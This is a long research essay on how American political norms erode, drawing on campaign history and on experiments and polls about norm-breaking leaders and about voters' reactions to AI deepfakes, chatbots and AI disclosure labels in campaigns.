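Democratic nominees did not follow Trump in withholding their tax returns. Hillary Clinton entered the 2016 general election with 24 years of returns in the public record, and the party's nominees in 2020 and 2024 also published theirs. Trump has been the only Republican presidential nominee after 2012, so it is still unclear whether his party has dropped the norm or only he has.

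Governors' races are a poor substitute for that missing evidence, because many candidates never followed the custom. An Associated Press review that the Press Herald carried in 2018 found that candidates in fewer than half of the 36 states electing governors had released even part of a return. In Pennsylvania, where most candidates had done so since the 1990s, all three Republicans refused that year, CBS News reported. But J. B. Pritzker, a Democratic billionaire, also withheld his full return in Illinois. In Massachusetts, the Democratic governor, Maura Healey, and two Republican challengers have all declined, according to WSAR's *All Three Mass. Gov. Candidates Promising Transparency*. Whether candidates for governor refuse depends at least as much on what their returns contain, and on whether anyone will make an issue of it, as on their party.

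Attempts to replace the norm with a law failed. In 2017, legislators in more than two dozen states proposed keeping presidential candidates off the ballot unless they published their tax returns. California's legislature passed such a bill, but Governor Jerry Brown, who had never released his own returns, vetoed it on constitutional grounds, according to MPR News' *Democratic state lawmakers try to get Trump tax returns, too* (2019). The state enacted a new version in 2019, but its Supreme Court struck it down before the 2020 primary. In December 2022, a House committee voted to publish six years of Trump's returns. Time described this as the first forced release of a presidential candidate's tax information, whereas the norm had relied on candidates feeling obliged to publish.

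### Television spots

The objection to selling a president in commercials was newer and weaker. Thomas Dewey, the Republican nominee in 1948, refused to use spots (advertisements of about a minute or less) because he thought them "undignified". In 1952 most strategists still preferred to buy half-hour slots for speeches. The Museum of the Moving Image's *1952 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson* describes how Rosser Reeves, an advertising executive known for an M&M's campaign, persuaded Dwight Eisenhower that spots placed beside popular programmes would reach more people for much less money. Eisenhower filmed forty in a day, reading his answers from cue cards. The agency found tourists near Radio City Music Hall to ask the questions.

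Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat, said Americans would be shocked by "such contempt for their intelligence" and added, "This isn't Ivory Soap versus Palmolive." He focused on eighteen half-hour speeches broadcast at 10:30 at night, some of which ran over and were cut off while he was still talking. But his side also ran spots that year, though he refused to appear in them. One was a crude cartoon implying that the conservative senator Robert Taft would control Eisenhower.

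By 1956 Stevenson had given that up as well. PBS's *The 30 Second Candidate* reports that the Democrats made hiring an agency a priority, but the leading firms leaned Republican and they had to settle for a smaller one. Stevenson starred in a series of five-minute advertisements filmed at his home in Libertyville, Illinois, which the Museum of the Moving Image's *1956 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson* describes as an effort to make him look less aloof. The party had copied the technique badly within weeks, but took four years to copy it in earnest.

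Eisenhower's television spots did him no visible harm, but they also gained him little. PBS judges that he would have won easily without them, and some people consider Nelson Rockefeller's 1966 race for governor of New York the first election won through television spots. The Democrats copied the method even though nobody had shown that it worked.

No law had changed. The low cost per viewer would have drawn both parties to spots eventually, as the Democrats' own efforts in 1952 suggest, so Eisenhower's example probably affected only how soon they spent seriously on them. Spots took much longer to dominate campaigns. Diamond (1992) writes in *The Spot* that political advertising was a sideshow in the 1950s and the main event by the 1980s.

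### General collapse and one-sided breach

Both parties gave up public financing within one election cycle, while after three elections only one has stopped releasing its nominees' tax returns. The difference has little to do with how strongly the public felt. Most voters wanted Trump to release his returns and most had never cared for public financing, but Obama and Trump each won after breaking a norm.

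The two norms differ in how much a nominee loses by keeping them when the opponent does not. A nominee who keeps to an $84 million limit against an opponent with several times as much can buy fewer advertisements and pay fewer staff. A nominee who publishes tax returns loses nothing when the opponent withholds theirs, and can press the opponent about it in every debate. In the terms of the competition model, only the use of private money takes votes from a rival who abstains.

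How fast a norm falls also depends on whether a candidate's own supporters care about it. A Democratic nominee who hid tax returns would offend nine in ten Democrats, whereas in 2007 majorities of both parties preferred their candidates to raise their own money. Trump got away with refusing to release his returns partly because his own voters came to accept it, which gave Democratic voters no reason to do the same.

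The norm against fake videos of opponents ought to erode as the norm against private money did, since the videos are meant to take votes. So far the American pattern looks more like the one for releasing tax returns. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that Republicans account for most of the spending on AI advertisements. One possible reason is that a party loses few votes by abstaining. The political scientist Alexander Coppock told Rahmanan that a single political advertisement shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points in experiments.

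### Norms that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the norms fell, so they can't be used to estimate how often a breach leads to a collapse. A historian writing in 2013 would have counted tax disclosure as a norm that had survived, citing five reluctant politicians or spouses as proof that pressure worked. Historians seldom write about norms that weaken and then recover. Erika Franklin Fowler, a professor of government at Wesleyan University, told Rahmanan, for instance, that the share of pure attack advertisements in 2026 was similar to past cycles and a little lower than in some. Many people nonetheless believe that American political advertising grows nastier at every election.

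These cases also give only a rough measure of speed, because presidential elections come every four years and one cycle is nearly the shortest delay that can appear in the record. Romney might have been ready to refuse public money in 2009, but he had no occasion to until 2012.

All three cases come from the United States, which has two dominant parties. Obama and Trump broke customs about their own finances, and Eisenhower broke one about taste, so none of the norms concerned lying about someone else. Voters who tolerated those breaches may be less forgiving of a candidate who fabricates an opponent's words.

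## Experiments on leaders who break norms

Researchers can't tell from the history of American campaigns whether a leader who broke a norm made voters care less about it or only revealed how little they already cared. Experiments can distinguish the two because researchers randomly assign who sees the leader break the norm. The main experiments study attacks on elections, open xenophobia and undemocratic promises, so they apply to AI in campaigns only by analogy.

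### Trump's attacks on the 2020 election

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, showed Americans real tweets by Donald Trump. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first session 2,151 people read 20 tweets, and most of them read 20 more a few days later. Half of each batch was the same for everyone and broke no norms. The other half was attacks on the integrity of elections for one group, tweets that broke other presidential norms for a second, and more ordinary tweets for a control group.

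Across the whole sample, the tweets had no clear effect on trust in elections, willingness to accept defeat or support for political violence. But the attacks on elections lowered trust in elections by a modest 0.24 standard deviations among the roughly one in three participants who approved of Trump, and raised it by 0.11 among those who disapproved.

People who approved of Trump also became more convinced that elections were rigged for the other party. This belief rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale after the first batch, but the average increase over all three rounds of questions was only 0.24. That implies an effect of about 0.15 in the later rounds, even though participants had read a second batch by then. The effect may have worn off, or the control group may have caught up, since Trump was making the same claims on the news every day.

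General support for democracy did not change in either camp. The belief that presidential candidates accept narrow defeats, the closest thing in the experiment to a descriptive norm, did not change either. Clayton and colleagues also looked for signs that people were getting used to such tweets. Anger and anxiety fell slightly with repetition, but most of the declines were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

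The experiment is therefore better evidence that a leader can change followers' beliefs about elections than that he can change their views on what is acceptable for politicians to do. It covered 17 days and one unusually dominant politician.

### Private views and public behaviour

On Bicchieri's account, a norm can weaken while private opinions stay the same. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) tested this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* by offering people money to do something shameful. In 2018 they offered 1,600 residents of the Pittsburgh area a dollar each to authorise a researcher-funded donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns to reduce immigration. Participants first read a quotation in which the group's founder argued for preserving a "European-American majority".

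Half the participants read that a website would report only percentages. The other half read wording that hinted their names might appear beside their decisions, where other local participants could see them. Each participant also read a short list of local facts that included one of two true statements about the 2016 election, either that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains Pittsburgh or that Trump had won the wider metropolitan area.

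| Statement participants read | Donated when promised anonymity | Donated when they expected to be seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won Pittsburgh's county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of an audience put off about a third of the people who would otherwise have donated among those who read that Clinton had won, but nobody among those who read that Trump had won. Reading that Trump had won made people think that more of their neighbours shared the founder's view. On average they guessed that 50.1% of local voters did, compared with 42.6% in the other group. It did not make them more xenophobic, since private willingness to donate was the same in both groups.

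Comparing the same act with and without an audience gives direct evidence about an injunctive norm, because the difference measures how much disapproval people expect. An ordinary opinion poll cannot separate fear of disapproval from conviction.

The evidence on speed comes from an earlier experiment, which Bursztyn and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk in the weeks before and after the 2016 election. Before the vote, people who expected a surveyor to learn of their decision were less likely to donate than people who expected anonymity. After Trump's victory, that gap disappeared. Other events in those weeks might have contributed, but the gap also closed among randomly chosen participants who were told before the vote about Trump's rising popularity. The researchers wrote in an early version of the paper, quoted in Chicago magazine's *How President Trump Is Eroding Norms*, that an unacceptable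 view could become normal "in a matter of weeks, if not days".

Penalties for breaking the norm also fell. In November 2018, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to the anti-immigration group. They gave an average of 88 cents to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, and 8% gave nothing. People who had donated privately, or in an area that Clinton won, received 78 to 81 cents, and around a fifth of the Democrats paired with them gave nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that where a view is popular, an observer can assume that a public donor was only going along with the neighbours. So once a norm starts to weaken, people who still dislike the behaviour have a reason to punish it less.

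An election result changed people's minds about the norm in these experiments, and a count of secret votes is more convincing than a politician's statements. Parties also seem to treat such counts as evidence of what voters think. Valentim found that when Swiss referendums showed far-right parties' positions to be more popular than expected, those parties became more exclusionary.

### How few voters punish their own side

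Voters can disapprove of a norm violation and still vote for the politician responsible. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) measured how often this happens. In 2018, 1,691 Americans each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age, profession and other details. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting the governor to prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct without revealing their sources.

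An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the choices from 50% to 38.3%. But many of the randomly assembled candidates were unlike any real politician. With the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in elections, the loss was only 3.5%.

Party loyalty protected candidates further. When respondents chose between their own party's candidate and the other party's, 63.1% picked their own. This fell to 54.8% if their own candidate held an undemocratic position, a loss of about 13% of the candidate's supporters. Most respondents had rated the same positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so they knew what they were excusing. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters are about 50% more lenient towards offenders from their own party. Respondents of both parties also punished tax offences and extramarital affairs more severely than attacks on democratic rules.

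A special election for Congress in Montana in May 2017 provided a real-world test. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from *The Guardian*. Most of the state's registered voters had already voted by post, while those voting in person had heard the news. Graham and Svolik compared how the two groups' votes had shifted since the previous election, precinct by precinct, and found that only politically moderate precincts punished him. Gianforte won by 50.2% to 44.1%, but his victory is weak evidence of how voters reacted because so many had voted before the assault. His failure to lose support in heavily partisan precincts is hard to explain except by loyalty.

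Graham and Svolik measured the penalty at one moment, so their results don't show that it was shrinking. Voters may always have been this lenient toward their own side, and *It's Not Just Trump* (2024) suggests that they had been for some time. Between 2006 and 2021, both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to accept violations of democratic norms when their own party held the presidency. Because this tolerance rises and falls with control of the White House, it is not a lasting weakening of the norms. But it does mean that they restrain a president least among voters of the president's own party, whose disapproval would matter most.

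### Who breaks the norm, and who objects

A mainstream politician can do more damage to a norm than an extremist who says the same thing. *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms* (Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, 2025) studied the norm against prejudice in Germany. The registered plan for the study, *The Effect of Elite Cues on the Anti-Prejudice Norm* (Valentim, Chua and colleagues, 2022), describes a survey of 2,000 people. Some read xenophobic statements by radical-right politicians, others read xenophobic statements by mainstream politicians, and a control group read about an unrelated topic. Radical-right statements provoked a backlash among people on the left, but similar statements by politicians of the mainstream right did not. The researchers suggest that this is because mainstream politicians speak for more people or have higher status. If backlash keeps a norm in force, a breach by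 a mainstream politician is dangerous because it provokes less backlash.

Other politicians can object when a candidate breaks a norm. In *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies*, Hobolt and Osnabrügge (2024) asked 4,012 English voters in February 2021 to choose between fictional parliamentary candidates. Each candidate had been in a controversy, such as encouraging online harassment of an opponent or claiming £20,000 of private spending as expenses. Voters also saw how several members of Parliament had responded, either from the candidate's own party or from another.

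| Response by members of Parliament | Change in the chance that voters chose the candidate, compared with no response |
|---|---|
| Defended the candidate | +2.8 points |
| Criticised the candidate | −2.9 points |
| Refused to work with the candidate | −5.8 points |
| Called for the candidate's expulsion from the parliamentary party | −7.4 points |

Hobolt and Osnabrügge argue that voters discount criticism when the critic loses nothing by making it, which would explain why the harsher responses had more effect. If they are right, condemnation from the candidate's own party should hurt the candidate more than condemnation from outside it, and praise from the party should help less. Responses from the candidate's own party were indeed worse for the candidate, but by only 1.8 points on average.

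The difference was larger in the situation that matters most for norms, when voters had to choose between an undemocratic candidate of their own party and a rival from another party who had committed only an ordinary misdemeanour. A response from the candidate's own party cut support by around 5 points, and so did a severe response. In contests between two candidates of the same party, severe responses cut support for the undemocratic one by 13 points, but which party responded made no significant difference, possibly because voters suspect competing colleagues of ulterior motives.

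Party colleagues can also repair some of the damage. Hobolt and Osnabrügge cite an experiment by Clayton and Willer in which messages from Republican politicians defending the 2020 result raised Republican voters' faith in it. Trump's tweets had lowered trust among the same kind of voters, so party loyalty can either raise or lower trust.

### Why other surveys find stable opinion

Surveys of the general public give less cause for concern than these experiments. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024) draws on repeated surveys of 45,095 Americans and a panel of 5,231 interviewed more than once. Overwhelming majorities of both parties opposed violations of democratic norms, even though many Republican politicians had denied the 2020 result. Opinion did not change during the divisive 2022 campaign, and people whose representatives denied election results were no more likely than others to express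 antidemocratic attitudes.

The disagreement with Clayton and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They also found no change in general support for democracy, and no clear effect of any kind across their whole sample. They found a change only in a specific belief about elections among one politician's followers, which questions about principles would miss.

The designs also compare different things. In an experiment, researchers show some people a lot of norm-breaking at once and measure soon afterwards how they differ from people who didn't see it. A 2022 survey questioned a public that had been hearing election denial for two years. Opinion might have been steady by then because the rhetoric had no effect, or because the effect had already happened.

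Surveys also let people condemn a violation without giving anything up, whereas Graham and Svolik made them give up a preferred candidate to do it. Both results can be true, so on the measures of speed, acceptance of violations may stay low while sanctions stay weak.

Even the level of support depends on how researchers measure it. Democracy Fund, an American foundation, reports that more than 80% of Americans call democracy a good political system, but fewer than half supported democratic norms consistently across several surveys over seven years. Consistent support is a much harder test than a single question. If 93% of people gave the democratic answer to each of ten questions, and their lapses were random, only 48% would give it to all ten. The low figure might reflect many people with occasional doubts more than a large group hostile to democracy.

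*Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with 2,200 Americans. Democrats and Republicans both valued democratic principles, but each badly underestimated how much the other did. Democrats thought the average Democrat valued these principles 56% more than the average Republican in one study and 77% more in the other. Republicans thought the average Republican valued them 82% and 88% more than the average Democrat. Believing this gives people an excuse to break norms first. However, Hobolt and Osnabrügge cite an experiment by Voelkel and colleagues in which correcting such misperceptions reduced support for undemocratic practices.

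### What carries over to AI in campaigns

The finding most likely to apply to AI fakes is that voters punish their own side lightly. It is less clear whether the penalty is too light to deter a fake. In the competition model, a campaign holds back if a fake would lose it more support than it gains. Coppock's estimate of 0.7 or 0.8 points for the effect of a single advertisement is well below the 3.5% that Graham and Svolik's more realistic candidates lost by taking an undemocratic position. That comparison suggests a fake would lose more support than it gained. But Graham and Svolik's respondents read about the breach in a short list of facts, while many real voters would never hear who made a video. Voters may also think a fake video less serious than prosecuting journalists.

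Hobolt and Osnabrügge's results give a reason to expect a harsher response. Their respondents punished conduct much more than talk. Compared with a candidate who had an affair, one who encouraged online harassment of an opponent lost 22.9 points, while one who argued that the government may ignore the courts lost 2.9. Making a fake video of an opponent is closer to harassment than to an opinion about the courts.

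If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, the most likely trigger for rapid change is a victory by a campaign that openly used fakes. People in Pittsburgh took Trump's local win in 2016 as a sign of what their neighbours thought about immigration, even though most of his voters had other reasons for choosing him. Rival campaigns might similarly take such a victory as a sign that voters accept deepfakes, even if most of the winner's voters had other reasons too. An anonymous opinion poll would not show the change, just as private donations did not show it in Pittsburgh.

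The comparison is weaker where the effect depends on a leader's following. Trump's tweets reached people who admired him, but few voters feel loyal to the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which posted the Schumer video. A committee's fake video should therefore shift opinion less than a president's would. Voters grow up with norms about elections, however, but have had only a few years to form views on synthetic video. Those newer views may be easier for a leader to change, though none of these experiments tested that.

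How a campaign defends a fake may also matter. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers led people to think of honesty either as speaking from conviction or as sticking to facts. Those who thought of it as sticking to facts were less willing to accept politicians' violations of democratic norms. A campaign would thus do better to argue that its fake video shows what an opponent really believes than to let viewers focus on whether he actually said it.

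Participants in all these experiments knew what the politician had said or done. A voter who thinks the Schumer video is real footage doesn't know that a norm was broken. So when voters don't punish a party for using a fake, it may be because the fake fooled them, not because they have stopped caring about the norm.

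## What voters think of campaigns that use AI, and whether they punish them

In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed Americans on fifteen uses of AI in campaigns. In June, they told people that a party had used AI, to test whether voters punish fakes that don't fool them. They found that people condemned invented videos of opponents but thought no worse of the parties responsible.

### What Americans object to

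The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in April 2024 with 1,199 respondents. Each rated nine of the fifteen uses, three drawn at random from each category (operations, outreach and deception). For each use, they said on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it worried them a lot and that it "is not how political campaigns should act". The table gives the share who answered above the midpoint.

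| Use of AI | Category | Not how campaigns should act | Worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting as invented supporters on social media | Deception | 70% | 76% |
| Deepfakes that flatter the campaign's own candidate | Deception | 69% | 72% |
| Deepfakes that show an opponent in a bad light | Deception | 68% | 72% |
| Writing to journalists as invented supporters | Deception | 64% | 69% |
| Calls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer | Deception | 64% | 69% |
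| Lifelike characters that talk with voters | Operations | 64% | 68% |
| Tailoring emails and call scripts | Outreach | 59% | 61% |
| Tailoring advertisements to individuals | Outreach | 58% | 64% |
| Funny or fantastical pictures of the campaign's own candidate | Operations | 57% | 56% |
| Choosing which voters to contact | Outreach | 56% | 56% |
| Drafting emails, speeches and policy papers | Operations | 55% | 63% |
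| Finding likely donors | Outreach | 55% | 58% |
| Testing messages on simulated focus groups | Outreach | 55% | 61% |
| Transcribing meetings and speeches | Operations | 53% | 54% |
| Planning volunteers' door-to-door routes | Operations | 48% | 50% |

About 480 people rated each use, so gaps of five or six points between rows could be chance.

Nearly half of respondents objected even to using AI to plan volunteers' routes, which no campaign norm forbids. So some of the 68% who objected to deepfakes of opponents were probably objecting to AI itself. The 20-point gap between the two answers is a better measure than the 68% of how much the fabrication adds to the objections.

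People disliked deepfakes of a campaign's own candidate as much as deepfakes of an opponent, so a candidate's consent apparently matters little to voters. They also objected to lifelike AI characters as often as they objected to calls from a machine posing as a volunteer.

### Disapproval without a penalty

For the first of two experiments, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 1,985 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. One group read that candidates of all parties use AI to make videos of their opponents in invented scenes. Another read about AI that drafts emails and speeches, and a third read about AI that tailors messages to individual voters. The control group read nothing.

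People who had read about the invented scenes worried more about AI in campaigns than the other groups did, and were more likely to say that campaigns should not act this way. They also felt less in control of their own lives. But they thought elections were just as fair, and their opinions of the parties did not fall.

Because this text blamed every party, it gave readers no reason to turn against one in particular. The second experiment named a party. It had 4,451 participants, in separate samples of nearly 1,500 Democrats, Republicans and independents each. A third of each sample read that Democratic candidates make such videos, a third read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. At least 85% of every group could say afterwards what the videos were and at least 91% could name the party, so most had read carefully.

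Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party were more likely than the control group to say that campaigns should not use AI, but they rated the party as favourably as before. Independents did not lower their ratings of either party. Jungherr and colleagues ruled out a substantial drop in any group's ratings using equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to dismiss.

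The result is bleaker than Graham and Svolik's, where a small share of respondents did abandon undemocratic candidates of their own party. One reason may be that Graham and Svolik asked people to choose between individual candidates, whereas Jungherr and colleagues asked for their opinion of "Democrats" or "Republicans" as a whole. Most people have held that opinion for years, and a few sentences about unnamed candidates are unlikely to change it. A voter might well stop supporting one senator over a fake video and still like the party.

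The participants also read about the videos instead of watching them. Jungherr and colleagues asked them to "picture a scenario" in which an opponent makes controversial statements, and described the videos as "frequently captivating". The scenario included no named victim or news coverage. The researchers accept that short texts may understate the effect of repeated exposure to vivid footage.

A small drop in the ratings could also have gone undetected. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings, a drop of less than about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale would more often than not have been indistinguishable from chance. Nobody knows how many votes a campaign would lose from a drop of that size, but small losses can decide close elections.

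People did turn against AI itself. In the first experiment, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI systems for the time being. In the control group 29% said yes, compared with 38% of those who had read about invented videos. In the second experiment support for a halt rose among Democrats whichever party they had read about. (It was higher among Republicans to begin with, at 39% in the control group against 28% of Democrats.)

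So a party that makes a fake keeps whatever votes the fake wins, while the resentment falls on AI developers and on every campaign that uses AI for harmless work. In the competition model, the cost c to the offender is close to zero, and one party's restraint does little to reduce resentment that its rivals also cause. Jungherr and colleagues doubt that the resentment will quickly lead to legislation, citing gun control, where Congress has been inactive despite strong public concern.

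### Why voters say they would punish AI

In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write its website, advertising and scripts for canvassers. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11.0% said they would be more likely, and 44.3% said it would make no difference.

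Taken literally, this would mean that using AI to draft a leaflet loses a campaign far more supporters than it gains. That is hard to believe, because many consultants now use AI every week and drafting is one of the milder uses in the Ipsos table.

Unlike participants in Graham and Svolik's experiment, respondents to this poll could say they would punish the candidate without giving anything up, because Verasight named no party and no opponent. Some of the 44.7% would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

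The wording also presupposes that voters know a campaign used AI. Most will never learn whether a person or an AI wrote a canvasser's script, so even voters who sincerely threaten to punish such campaigns would seldom act on it.

The Jungherr experiments probably understate the penalty, for the reasons given above. Voters probably do penalize a candidate whose use of AI becomes known, but far less than they tell pollsters they would. Experiments that ask about a particular campaign or candidate have found penalties in that range.

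### Penalties for campaigns that use chatbots

In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in Britain and 1,800 in the United States to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The description varied at random in whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade them.

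The chatbot made the outreach less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. It also lowered opinions of the organisation behind the outreach by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain, about 0.4 standard deviations in both. Openly trying to persuade people had a smaller effect on opinions of the organisation, lowering them by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain. Americans and Britons reacted similarly, although British campaigns are shorter and face stricter rules on spending and broadcasting.

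This is the kind of measured penalty that was missing in 2024. The most likely explanation is that participants had no loyalty to the campaign, which they had just read about and which disagreed with them. If so, single-issue groups, referendum campaigns and new parties risk more by using AI openly than the Democrats or Republicans do. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not compare familiar and unfamiliar organisations, and the penalty may also arise because a chatbot that tries to argue with people annoys them more than a fake video of someone else.

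This penalty was limited to participants' opinion of the organisation, and they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. Those who thought AI was risky rated the organisation even lower, which suggests that the penalty could grow or shrink with public fear of AI.

### What happens when an advertisement carries a label

Two experiments have tested how voters react to AI labels on campaign ads. Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran the first in 2024, with a thousand participants according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads, study finds*. Each participant watched two ads for fictional county candidates, who were Republicans, Democrats or had no clear party. Some ads carried the label Michigan law requires, which says the video "has been manipulated by technical means", some carried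 Florida's, which mentions generative AI, and some had no label.

AI labels on political ads made viewers think worse of the candidate who used AI, Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. In attack ads, the attacker's ratings fell, while ratings of the person attacked did not change.

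The labels lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates without a party, but not of candidates from the other party. Brennen's team had predicted the opposite. Brennen thinks people already rated the other side so low that their ratings had little room to fall. This matters because advertisements rarely change which candidate people choose. They do more to raise money and turn out a candidate's existing supporters, who are the people the labels put off.

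The second experiment came from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which represents the people who make campaign advertisements. The foundation presented the results in March 2026 as *Disclosed But Not Understood*. The researchers made two versions of an advertisement in which an invented candidate for mayor promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. Both used the same script, but in one, AI had generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Each viewer saw one version, with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

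Approval dropped sharply as soon as an AI disclaimer appeared on a campaign advertisement, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers then paid closer attention to the advertisement, but with more suspicion. This happened even when the advertisement contained no AI, so the label alone was enough to lower trust. Disclaimers in large type measurably lowered trust, whereas many people missed those in small type. Viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

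The consultants want lighter labeling rules, so they have an interest in this result. Their wording may also have inflated it, because the line begins with the accusatory word "manipulated" and Brennen found that reactions depended on a label's exact words. He also found that people who saw Michigan's label, which says "manipulated" but does not mention AI, tended to think of ordinary video editing. The drop in trust might be smaller for a plainer notice such as "made with AI". Still, Brennen's team was not selling advertisements, and its experiment agrees with the consultants' on the main point.

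AI labels seem to hurt candidates more than they weaken arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read messages about public policies, labeled as written by either an AI or a human. Nearly all (94.6%) believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were, except that older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment measured opinions on policies, not candidates, so a label could still somewhat reduce trust in a candidate without making the message less persuasive.

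The research company MediaScience tested four ways of adding AI labels to commercial video ads and found no decline on any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. The penalty may therefore be specific to politics, where viewers are already wary of being misled.

### The incentive to hide

A campaign that labels its AI content loses support, while one that says nothing loses support only if somebody exposes it. Suppose a label loses a candidate 1 point of support, and exposure as a secret user of AI loses 4. Hiding AI use then loses less support on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If exposure does as little damage as the Jungherr experiments suggest, hiding is the better strategy at almost any chance of being caught, and only a legal penalty or a platform's own label would change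 that.

Labels also fail to distinguish minor uses of AI from serious ones. Florida's rule covers every use of generative AI in a political advertisement, Brennen said, so a campaign that used it to tidy up a background must carry the same label as one that invented a speech. Both face the same penalty from voters, even though the first did almost nothing to offend them. That gives the first campaign a strong reason not to disclose its use of AI.

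Most states avoid that problem by requiring labels only on deceptive material, but Brennen's respondents liked this approach less than the other two he described, which were labeling all AI content and banning deceptive uses. Similarly, Verasight found in 2026 that 73.7% of adults wanted campaigns to disclose AI every time they used it to write or generate messages, while only 8.0% wanted disclosure for misleading content alone. Voters thus want universal disclosure, the rule that most penalizes campaigns that use AI lightly and honestly.

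A campaign that has to label its AI content can make the label small. In autumn 2025 the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, released a fake video of his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff. Critics called its small disclaimer barely legible on a phone, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns' fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026). Given what the AAPC Foundation found about small type, such a label lets a campaign claim it disclosed its use of AI while avoiding most of the penalty from voters.

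Campaigns behave as this reasoning predicts. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 505 randomly chosen X posts by American candidates in which their software had detected an AI-made image. Neither the candidate nor the platform disclosed the use of AI in any of them. Among thousands of campaign websites, they found one with a notice that it contained AI content, and the notice didn't specify which content.

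Some of those 505 images were probably made without AI. In a test on 340 images, half of them made without AI, the software wrongly flagged about one in ten of the non-AI images, or 5.2% of the whole set. It flagged only 6.1% of the candidates' images, so false alarms could account for many of the 505. State law would also not have required labels on many of the genuine AI images. The missing labels are therefore weak evidence that campaigns are breaking the law, but they do show that hardly any campaigns voluntarily disclose using AI.

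Some candidates have instead advertised that they did not use AI. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026, put "Made by humans, not AI" on an advertisement, as Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. In the competition model, he was trying to gain the reward r for abstaining from AI. None of these experiments measured whether voters reward abstaining.

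### Is acceptance rising?

If the norm against fabricating an opponent's words were losing public support, fewer people should object each year. No pollster appears to have asked similar samples the same question over several years, so the best available test is to compare the most similar questions. The polls are by Jungherr and colleagues and Verasight, by Napolitan News Service (2025), by Marist University (reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026), and by the AAPC Foundation (reported by Shuham).

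| When | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1,199 adults | Are deepfakes that show opponents in a bad light "not how political campaigns should act"? | 68% agreed |
| July 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | How likely are politicians to abuse AI to harm their opponents? | 77% very or somewhat likely |
| March 2026 | Adults (Marist) | Will AI-generated political content spread misinformation about the midterm elections? | 85% yes |
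| May 2026 | 1,000 adults | Would you be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write its materials? | 45% less likely |
| Reported October 2026 | 1,568 likely voters | Is it acceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said? | About 90% "completely unacceptable" |

Only the first and last questions concern the same conduct, and their results suggest that acceptance is not rising. To express disapproval, the AAPC Foundation's respondents had to choose a stronger phrase than Ipsos's did, yet a larger share chose it. This was true whether or not the question said the video carried a disclosure, so voters do not think a label makes such a video acceptable.

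The two figures suggest that a large majority objected in 2024 and still did in 2026, after a midterm campaign full of AI advertisements. They don't prove that disapproval has grown, because the polls differed in two ways. One sampled likely voters, who follow politics more closely than adults in general. The later question was also about a worse offence, putting invented words in someone's mouth rather than showing them in a bad light.

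The questions about likelihood instead measure what people expect politicians to do. By 2025 about three-quarters of voters expected politicians to abuse AI against each other. Voters still condemn fabricated videos but do not expect politicians to refrain from using them. In Bicchieri's account a norm depends on two expectations, and one of them, that others will comply, already looks weak. No comparable poll exists from before the technology spread, so this expectation may never have been strong.

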